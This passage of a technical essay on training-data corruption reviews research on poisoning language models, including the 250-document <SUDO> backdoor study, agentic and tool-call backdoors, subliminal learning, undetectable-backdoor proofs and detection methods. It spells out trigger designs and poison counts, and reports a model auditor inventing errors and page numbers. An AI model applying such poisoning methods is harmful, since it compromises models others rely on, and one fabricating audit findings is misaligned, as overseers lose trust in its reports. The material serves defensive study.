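Text filters rejected much more, 49% to 99.9% depending on the pipeline, but not because of the mistakes. Most rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

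Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive, that came from Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, which are sites that feed crawlers endless generated pages. They also found one of the trap pages in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus. Before analysing the archived pages, they checked each one against the hash Common Crawl had recorded. The matches showed that the pages hadn't changed since the crawler stored them, but they were already nonsense when they were hashed. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these pages, so the harm they do is unknown.

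### Three assumptions that fail

The comparison between disks and training data breaks down because storage engineers can make three assumptions that dataset builders can't:

| Assumption | On a disk | In a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A correct original exists | The bytes that the program wrote | Often only what a web server happened to send |
| Faults are random | A scratch or a firmware bug takes no account of the checksum | An author can choose the error and publish it before anyone computes a hash |
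| Harm doesn't depend on meaning | A bad block usually costs one block, whatever it held | A few documents with a common message can change what a model does |

Sometimes an original exists outside the corpus, such as the printed *Bacteriological Reviews*, and a new scan of it would correct the text. But if a web page had a wrong date when it was first published, there is no better version of the page to restore.

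Errors that the table calls "random" can still come in clusters. NetApp's did, and a checksum caught them anyway because nothing steered them towards valid patterns. The figure of 2^(−*r*) doesn't apply to a person who writes a false document and waits for a collector to hash it. That person doesn't need to break SHA-256, and neither would the Wikipedia vandals in Carlini and colleagues' snapshot attack.

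In storage, an engineer can usually estimate the harm from the amount of damaged data, although one bad pointer can make a whole file system unreadable. For training data, this estimate can be badly wrong.

### How few documents are enough

In 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger corpus dilutes a fixed number of poisoned documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier experiments had given the attacker a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could place.

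The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears in its input. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

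The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and twice the usual amount of clean data. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. They then gave each model 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

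One hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 planted it in models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016% of its training data.

The longest runs of bad blocks in the NetApp study could damage even more text than that. Such damage would probably teach a model nothing in particular because the garbage would follow no common cue, though this is an inference. The poisoned documents also consist largely of garbage, but the same trigger always comes before it.

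Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

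The study tested only simple behaviours, its largest model was small by current standards, and its pretrained models didn't go through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its account of the work that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen page into a training set, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer instead of adding more pages.

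### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Two later studies put poisoned models through that further training and found opposite trends. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. At least one of 32 attempts triggered it on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

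Those results used 0.1% poisoned data, or about 100 million tokens, so they don't show that 250 documents can plant a complex behaviour. However, the largest model sometimes showed the backdoor when only 1 in 200,000 tokens was poisoned. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 experiments.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a milder effect, in which text planted in public discussions made a model favour one name over another. At the highest poisoning rate, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours in mostly different sizes of model, so both trends may be real, and developers can't count on later training to remove the influence of bad data.

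The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to give a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden habit of making unauthorised tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, since 750 were about as ineffective at 49% of the data as at a small share.

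*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. Let π be the poisoned fraction of the data and α the trigger strength that the attack needs. If the neuron can't adapt its features, α grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can, α grows only as π^(−1/4), because training builds a detector for the trigger. For example, when the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger if the features are fixed but only 10 times stronger if they can adapt. Dilution is therefore a weaker defence than it seems, but the model doesn't show that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, since the trigger must still get somewhat stronger.

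### The cost of looking for them

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. By the sampling formula used for stored blocks, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one must read

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 250/10⁹) ≈ 12 million

documents. At one minute each, that is 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every poisoned document. A hash comparison almost never misses a damaged file, but a reader can miss a poisoned document. An inspector who notices only half of them would have to read 24 million documents instead of 12 million. An inspector who wrongly flags one good document in 1,000 would also raise about 12,000 false alarms while reading 12 million documents.

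Language models read faster than people but may not find defects reliably. Zhang and colleagues asked six models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three human annotators reached 0.92 among themselves.

Finding one poisoned document doesn't make the rest harmless. To cut the number from 250 to 100, the level at which the attack failed in the 2025 experiments, the inspector would have to read about 600 million documents at random to find the 150 to remove. But if every poisoned document contains the same odd trigger, an inspector who spots it in the first one can find the rest with a single text search.

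### Traits that pass through harmless data

Each poisoned document in a backdoor experiment contains something strange. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the data looks harmless even to a careful reader.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982" and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

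Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, a training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's on any data also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the teacher's preference too. In their experiments, the transfer mostly failed when the two models started from different weights.

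*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. An instruction such as "You love owls" shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four animals, adding the shift directly to an untrained copy of the model never changed its preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

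Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In their tests the effect was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained and tested with the same standard instruction named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers, but without that instruction the figure was only about 13%, not far above the original 9%.

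Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. They also found that the teacher and student needn't share their starting weights, although it helps a great deal. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much it had typically risen in those cases:

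| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row includes one student whose preference rose by 61 points, so a small median doesn't rule out a large effect. For the comparison, Tang and colleagues had planned to use published PolyPythias models whose starting weights were supposed to differ. They discovered that the weights had not come from different seeds, another case of an intact file with the wrong description, and had to train their own models.

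They also tested which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. They tallied the first number in each of the teacher's 10,000 answers, then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from that tally. These artificial lists still transferred 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in some models than in others.

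In the Pythia case, part of the preference lies in how often each number occurs across the whole set. No individual record is wrong, and neither a hash nor a careful reading of any one list would reveal the preference. With a lineage record of which model wrote each synthetic text and what instructions it had, a developer could at least identify the risk. This is an inference from the experiments, which mainly covered animal preferences in small models. In Pythia, the largest transfers between different models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability got worse.

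### What the impossibility proofs cover

Some researchers have asked whether bad data or a tampered model can always be detected in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

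"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. One of the paper's constructions defeats any tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. For example, a loan model approves any application whose minor details contain a valid digital signature made with the key of the company that trained the model. Valid signatures are so rare that a tester will practically never hit one by chance, just as randomly damaged data rarely matches its original checksum.

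Another construction works even against a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes data through randomly chosen functions and then fits a simple model to the results. The dishonest company uses the right data and the right algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who could detect this efficiently could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

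Every hash of the training data would match in this case. A deterministic replay would pass too, since the same random numbers would produce the same backdoored model. As a remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

This proof assumes a dishonest trainer, not an honest developer whose corpus contains bad documents. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Their proof for testers with full access covers random Fourier features and a simple type of network with one hidden layer, not language models. A user may also be able to disable an undetectable backdoor by adding random noise to each input, provided they know roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

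*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor in training data from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of how the clean data is structured. For example, many of the horse photographs in a well-known image collection carried the same source tag, and researchers reported in 2019 that a model had learned to recognise horses by the tag. An attacker who wanted a model to associate the tag with horses could have produced the same files.

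Every method for detecting backdoors therefore relies on some assumption about the data, even if its inventors don't state it. Khaddaj and colleagues state theirs, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set, and their method has a guarantee under that assumption. An informed person can still succeed without such an assumption, since anyone who knows what a horse is can see that the tag is irrelevant. Similarly, a microscopist can distinguish "vegetative electron microscopy" from a new technique that few papers have mentioned yet, which is impossible from word counts alone.

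A more recent proof, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), favours the defender. It covers attackers who influence a model only through the labels or responses in its training data. For the backdoor to work, the training program must be able to learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn.

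In tests on four language models, the attacker could implant backdoors triggered by simple secret rules, and the defender could work out those rules. Neither side succeeded with a cryptographically hard rule. In Kaneko's proof, the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor and must work out the rule from them. The proof does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists, and a developer with a billion unlabelled documents has no such examples to start from.

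### Traces that bad data leaves

These proofs describe the worst case, and real corruption is often easier to detect. The chemist who noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" needed no statistics, because the phrase was absurd. Poisoned examples tend to be easy for a model to learn, since they all repeat one simple connection. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses this tendency to look for them. After training, most of the examples with the lowest loss were poisoned, but some harmless examples had equally low loss, so no fixed cut-off separated the two groups cleanly.

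Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. The advantage depends on the defender keeping the exact training data and having some idea of what to look for.

Even a known error can be awkward to remove. A filter could delete every document that contains the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it would also delete their own article explaining the mistake.

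## Searching for bad data without a reference copy

If nobody has a hash of the correct data, the only way to find bad documents is to judge their content. Every method relies on some assumption about what good data looks like, and all of them make mistakes.

Even a low error rate causes trouble when bad documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 1,000 are bad. A detector catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

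| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad documents | 900 | 100 |
| Good documents | 9,999,990 | 989,999,010 |

The detector flags about ten million documents, of which 900 are bad, or about one in 11,000. At one minute each, checking them all would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. For half the flagged documents to be bad, the detector could flag only about one good document in 1.1 million.

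A hash mismatch, by contrast, is near-certain evidence that the data changed, because a false alarm happens only if the recorded hash or the machine checking it is faulty.

Combining detectors helps if their mistakes are independent. Three detectors with the rates above would all flag 729 of the bad documents and about 1,000 of the good ones, so 42% of the joint flags would be right. In practice, detectors tend to misclassify the same unusual documents, so the gain is smaller.

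The owner could also delete all ten million flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 1% of the corpus and leave 100 bad documents, which were too few to reliably plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Whether the deletion is worthwhile depends on which good documents are in that 1%.

### Format and range checks

The easiest checks to run test whether a record has a valid form. A program can confirm that a file decodes as text, that a record has all its fields, that a date isn't in the future and that a piece of code parses. If thousands of documents have exactly the same length, a program probably cut them off at a limit.

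These checks only catch damage that produces something invalid, and damage often doesn't. Most text files use UTF-8, which stores each plain English character as one byte with a top bit of 0. In English text, flipping that bit in the letter "a" makes the file invalid, so a decoder reports an error. Flipping one of the other seven bits gives "c", "e", "i", "q", "A", "!" or a backtick, all of which are valid. Checking for valid UTF-8 therefore catches about one flipped bit in eight.

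Encoding errors are easier to find. When a program reads UTF-8 text as if it were in an older encoding, "é" becomes "Ã©", which hardly ever occurs in real writing. For *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) ran a repair tool on a Somali web collection that its publishers had already cleaned, and the tool changed at least one character in 56.1% of the documents. That may overstate the damage, because the tool also straightens curly quotation marks by default. Dahir had earlier found that 17.3% of the collection's documents were exact duplicates.

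Scanned books need different rules. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses four signs of a scanning error: a stray symbol inside a word, a digit joined to a letter, a capital after a small letter, and a word of four or more letters without a vowel. These rules flagged 1.83% of 3.11 billion scanned words and 0.26% of the words in a clean collection. If the second figure is a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, about 1.57% of the scanned words are probable errors. "Vegetative electron microscopy" would pass all four rules because each word is spelled correctly.

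A trained model can find subtler scanning errors. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a 400-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked the errors. It labels individual words as likely errors without needing the original page, but it is too slow to scale well to very large corpora.

Sudden shifts between shards or crawls can reveal problems that are not visible in any single record. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model tools for querying the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus. They asked it to find systematic defects and write a test for each. The largest defect was a content farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages on two free hosting domains. These pages were almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl from 2023.

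The farm's pages looked fine individually. Their average score for being in Slovak was 0.98, and none had enough near-copies to count as a duplicate. But they averaged 1,011 words, compared with about 406 for the rest of the corpus. If the other pages in the 2023 crawl were typical, the farm would have raised that crawl's average length to about 640 words, which a simple chart would show.

A native speaker judged a blind sample of 19 farm pages and found 74% of them defective, compared with 8% of 25 random documents. The speaker's labels supported six of the model's seven findings and contradicted the seventh, a supposed farm of machine-translated pages.

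Once written, the tests scan the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds because they use only metadata that earlier programs had computed. Having a language model classify every document from its first 400 characters would cost between $12,000 and $90,000 per pass. At the same prices, a pass over a billion documents would cost roughly $0.5 million to $3.4 million.

Range checks can also raise many false alarms. In the same corpus, 40.4% of documents had a language score above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The excess was at most 0.00001 and came from a numerical convention, so the text was unaffected. Šuppa and colleagues also warn that their limits on each defect's share apply to the corpus as a whole. Ordinary variation can push a single crawl past all seven limits.

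Sampling makes it practical to compute statistics on the text itself. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) builds a tokenizer from a small part of a corpus. Tokenizers merge characters that often occur together, so common spam phrases tend to become single tokens. With a 0.25% sample, the audit ran 148 times faster than on the full data. It estimated the rate of polluted content at 0.5% in one corpus and 83% in another, mostly adult material. This method finds common pollution, but it would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

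### Comparing sources and dates

Independent sources are the closest thing a corpus has to redundant disks. If three websites give the date of a treaty and one disagrees with the other two, that one is probably wrong. If each site is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Copying between websites removes the benefit of voting. If two of the three sites took the date from the same page, they always agree, so their date wins whether it is right or wrong. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single site.

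*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, a 2009 paper on finding such dependence, points out that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Suppose two independent sites list the same 1,000 dates with 90% accuracy each, and each date has ten equally likely wrong values. They should agree on about 810 correct dates and one wrong one. If they share 20 wrong dates, one has almost certainly copied from the other, or both have copied from a third.

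But finding shared mistakes requires knowing which values are false, which is what the comparison was meant to establish. The usual solution is a loop in which a program guesses the true values, uses them to estimate each source's accuracy and who copied from whom, gives copied votes less weight, and guesses again. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes harder cases, in which several sites copy from the same source or a claim passes through a chain of copiers.

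These methods were designed for tables of facts. To use them on a web corpus, a developer would first have to extract claims from prose, which introduces errors. Most sentences in a corpus also have no second source to compare against.

Dataset builders also copy from other datasets. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong answers in language-model benchmarks to older datasets, from which the builders had copied them unchanged. Two benchmarks that agree on an answer may therefore be only one piece of evidence for it.

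A program can also compare dated snapshots of a single page. If the page lists a town's population as 12,000 in three monthly crawls and 120,000 in the fourth, the last figure is suspect. This method works best against brief vandalism, such as the Wikipedia edits in Carlini and colleagues' snapshot attack. It depends on the page being right most of the time, and it can't detect an error that was there from the start. A change may also be a correction, so the program should flag the difference instead of restoring the older version.

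### Outliers and wrong labels

An outlier detector scores how unusual each document is and flags the most unusual ones. A common score is perplexity, where a higher value means a more unusual document. The method relies on bad data looking unusual.

Text from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds deliberate mistakes to web crawlers, does not have unusually high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 31 for its text and 42 for ordinary documents from FineWeb, so by this measure the false text was more normal. Trained quality filters also favored the false text. One filter rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

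Where each item has a label, a detector can look for labels that don't fit. The best-known method is confident learning:

1. Divide the data into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and have it predict the labels of the part it hasn't seen.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class on items that carry its label. Suppose the average for "memo" is 0.8.
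3. Find items whose predicted probability for another class exceeds that class's average. A page labelled "letter" with a 0.9 probability of being a memo counts as a likely memo.
4. Tally these cases for every pair of classes to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag the likely ones.

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method on ten well-known test sets, including ImageNet, and had people check the flagged items. They estimated that about 3% of the labels were wrong. Developers had been using those sets to rank models whose scores differed by less than 3 percentage points.

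Later tests of the method produced very different results. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with both random and human labelling errors. The method ranked wrong labels above right ones in 96.7 to 99.8% of comparisons, and it flagged only 0.3% of the images in the clean version.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a harder test of confident learning. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types. Larson and Leach reviewed every page and found that 11.8% of the labels in the test portion were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated 2.0 to 6.0%, depending on the model, and found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the bad labels. Of the labels it flagged, 40 to 57% were bad.

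The most accurate of the 11 models found the fewest errors. A likely reason, though this is an inference, is that many of the errors were systematic. Of the pages that reviewers moved out of the "letter" class, 84% were memos. A good model trained on such data learns to classify these memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels. Confident learning needs the prediction to differ from the label, which is much more likely with the random errors on CIFAR-10.

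Precision of about 50% is useful when one label in nine is wrong, but precision would fall sharply if errors were rare. One of the models caught 22.8% of the bad labels and flagged about 4% of the good ones. With one bad document in a million, the same rates would give around 180,000 false alarms for each correct flag.

Comparing many models' answers to a benchmark can reveal bad questions. Land and Bikel did this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. People judged 81% of the flagged questions mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method requires many models and a fixed set of questions, so it suits a benchmark better than a web corpus.

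### Asking a language model to read the data

Language models can look for false content as well as malformed data. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in each of 150 academic papers. They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 21 of the 36 errors in 12 papers given to it up to seven at a time, and 4 of the 144 errors in the other 48, given to it eight at a time.

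In the larger job, the model also reported errors that weren't in any paper, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. The researchers supplied the papers as web links, so the model may have failed to open many of them. They tested one free service, once at each scale, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models. Their remedy is to search the document for the exact words the model quotes and discard the report if they aren't there. This takes little effort and applies to any model. It removes invented quotations, but checking whether a real sentence is false still requires a person or another source.

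### Detecting deliberate poison

Filters designed for ordinary bad data offer little protection against poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues ran three published poisoning datasets and clean versions of the same documents through standard corpus filters. The pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

Specialised detectors do better against the attacks they were built for, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can adjust the data to avoid it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data and found that none reliably stopped its attack, although some stopped standard ones. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected a problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested its own filter, designed for datasets that combine text with other media, against adaptive attacks and reports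 that some weaknesses remain. It adds that removing a document doesn't prove that its contributor meant harm.

Testing the trained model avoids judging a billion documents, but it has the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method for identifying which task an attacker has poisoned in a fine-tuned model. At its most sensitive settings, the method identified the right task in up to 72 poisoned models. When the researchers raised the threshold until the method flagged none of the 30 clean models in one group, it identified the right task in only 27 poisoned models and still flagged one of 48 clean models in another group.

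### Tracing behaviour back to documents

Sometimes the first sign of bad data is a model that behaves badly. Data attribution works backwards from an output to the training examples that contributed to it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for each document would take far too much computation.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let *q* be the output in question, *z* a training example and *L* the loss. The influence score is

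I(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Each ∇L is a gradient, the list of weight changes that would raise the loss on that text fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights move. If the two gradients point the same way after the correction for H, training on *z* made *q* more likely.

The simplest version leaves out H and takes the dot product of the gradients. In a model with two weights, suppose the output's gradient is (0.2, −0.1). An example with gradient (0.4, −0.2) scores 0.2 × 0.4 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.10, so it supported the output. An example with gradient (−0.1, 0.3) scores −0.05, so it worked against the output.

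The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. H is also far too large to compute exactly, so all practical methods approximate it. Even with an approximation, computing a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on the corpus once.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether high scores identify the right examples. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain feature, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the capital of Poland. Comparing the models confirmed which sentences had taught the feature. The researchers then tested whether three influence methods would find those sentences. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the feature. A sentence can score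 highly because it resembles the output in some other way.

Results on larger models are also mixed. In an earlier study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, documents supporting a factual answer appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55% of cases. In another, a standard keyword search was better at retrieving documents that stated a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that gradient methods do better on other benchmarks. A keyword search takes little compute, so it makes sense to try that first. It would probably be enough for a phrase as odd as "vegetative electron microscopy".

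### Loss spikes

A sudden jump in training loss occurs at a known step, so developers can find the batch the model was training on. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool that extracts it. The batch may not be the cause, though, because unstable settings or a faulty chip can also cause a spike.

The best-documented case comes from OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its training data and code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that an earlier OLMo model had frequent spikes during training, and that many of the batches where they occurred contained a short sequence of tokens repeated many times in a row. The developers removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens occurred 32 or more times in a row. The training program also checked for such repetition as it loaded the data and left the repeated tokens out of the loss. When the developers compared two training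 runs, the one with this second check had far fewer spikes in the gradient, though some remained.

A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. The same sequence also appeared in batches that caused no spike. The developers changed several other parts of the training method too, so the filter doesn't account for all of OLMo 2's greater stability.

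*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as one token repeated throughout. It also describes 16 regular drops in the loss during each training phase. The developers had sorted the samples in each of 16 shards by hash, so copies of a sample were in about the same place in every shard. The model predicted these duplicates unusually well each time it reached them. The developers left them in because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult.

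Many developers skip the suspect data. During the training of Google's PaLM in 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batches around it. When the team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike, which suggests that the data was harmful only in combination with a particular state of the weights.

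*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) gives stronger evidence against blaming the data. In a 162-million-parameter model, the researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average and restored the earlier optimizer state, but the spikes came back later. They concluded that the instability came from the model and optimizer, and that filtering batches did not address the cause.

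The need for skipping varies widely between training runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a rule that skips five updates when the gradient becomes too large, and only two batches in the whole run triggered it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), spikes continued throughout the training of the 375-billion-parameter model, and 69% of those in the first phase occurred on branches that the developers later abandoned for an earlier checkpoint.

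*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a gentler policy of skipping the update and putting the data back at a random later point. This keeps good documents that caused trouble only because of when they arrived. It could also test the data, since a batch that causes trouble twice is more suspicious than one that does so once. Under any policy, the lineage record should list the skipped batches, or a later replay will use different data from the original run.

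The absence of loss spikes is weak evidence that the data is sound. Fluent text with a false date is easy for a model to predict, so training on it doesn't cause a spike.

### What filters remove by mistake

Detectors flag unusual documents, so the ten million false alarms in the opening example would disproportionately be good documents that are written in a rare dialect, report a surprising fact or express a minority opinion. If a dialect accounts for one million of the billion documents, wrongly flagging and discarding 40% of them would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate.

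Real filters have shown biases of this kind. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the banned-word list used for C4, a large web corpus, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. *AboutMe* (2024) examined ten filters using website owners' descriptions of themselves. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that removal rates in that study differed by topic and region, and cites another study in which GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from larger, wealthier and urban schools. *Language Models* (2023) points out that what such filters treat as quality doesn't match truthfulness.

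Filters can reject the kind of text they were meant to favour. Dahir scored each Somali document by how many of its five-character sequences also appeared in longer Wikipedia articles, then dropped the lowest-scoring 15%. This removed 20.6% of the Wikipedia articles still in the dataset, but only 5.8% of the documents from one of the web collections. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 13% of Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb filters, compared with 0.3% of genuine technical documentation.

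Comparing sources has a similar weakness. In 1930, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, so comparing textbooks from that year would have marked the correct account as an error. A program that removes every claim that most sources contradict would also remove new discoveries and corrections of old mistakes.

The losses add up when developers apply several filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that three common rules each kept between 28% and 50% of the tokens in a web collection when used on their own, while a fuller set kept 13%. The experiments also suggest that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, so developers can often use a looser filter. But resilience to poor writing and junk doesn't show that models resist deliberate poison, which can work in tiny amounts.

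Filters lose less good text when they remove smaller pieces. In the Polish corpus, the median scanned document had 1.59% suspicious words and the worst had 20.89%. Throwing out whole documents would have lost mostly good text, so the developers removed bad lines instead. Developers should also measure how much each filter removes from each source, language and dialect, using samples that people have judged to be good, because a filter with an overall false alarm rate of 1% can still have a rate of 40% for a small group.

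## Repairing the damage

The simplest repair is to overwrite the corrupted data with a good copy. This fails if the supposedly good copy is also corrupted, or if someone confuses the two, so the first step is to verify the copy that will be used for the repair.

### Rebuilding a block or a shard

When a block in a NetApp system fails its checksum, the system rebuilds it from the other disks in its group. Bairavasundaram and colleagues note that the system also verifies those disks' checksums. Without that step, a second bad block would produce a wrong result, which the system would then store with a valid checksum.

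A damaged shard can be repaired in the same order, though this is an inference from how disk blocks are repaired. The operator hashes the second copy, checks the hash against the manifest, copies the shard to a new file and hashes that file too. The new file replaces the damaged one only after both hashes match the manifest. Replication software that treats the most recently changed copy as correct can skip these checks and overwrite the last good copy.

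A damaged file is worth keeping for a while because its intact records may help repair another damaged copy. If record 17 is bad in one copy and record 90,212 is bad in the other, the operator can use record hashes to identify the good records and assemble a complete shard from the two.

### How a scrub can make an error permanent

The four-bit blocks from the first section show how a repair can destroy the information it needs. Here D2 goes bad without an error message, and a scrub then compares the data with the parity:

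| | D1 | D2 | D3 | Parity on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 1010 | 0110 | 0011 | 1111 |
| After D2 goes bad | 1010 | 0111 | 0011 | 1111 |
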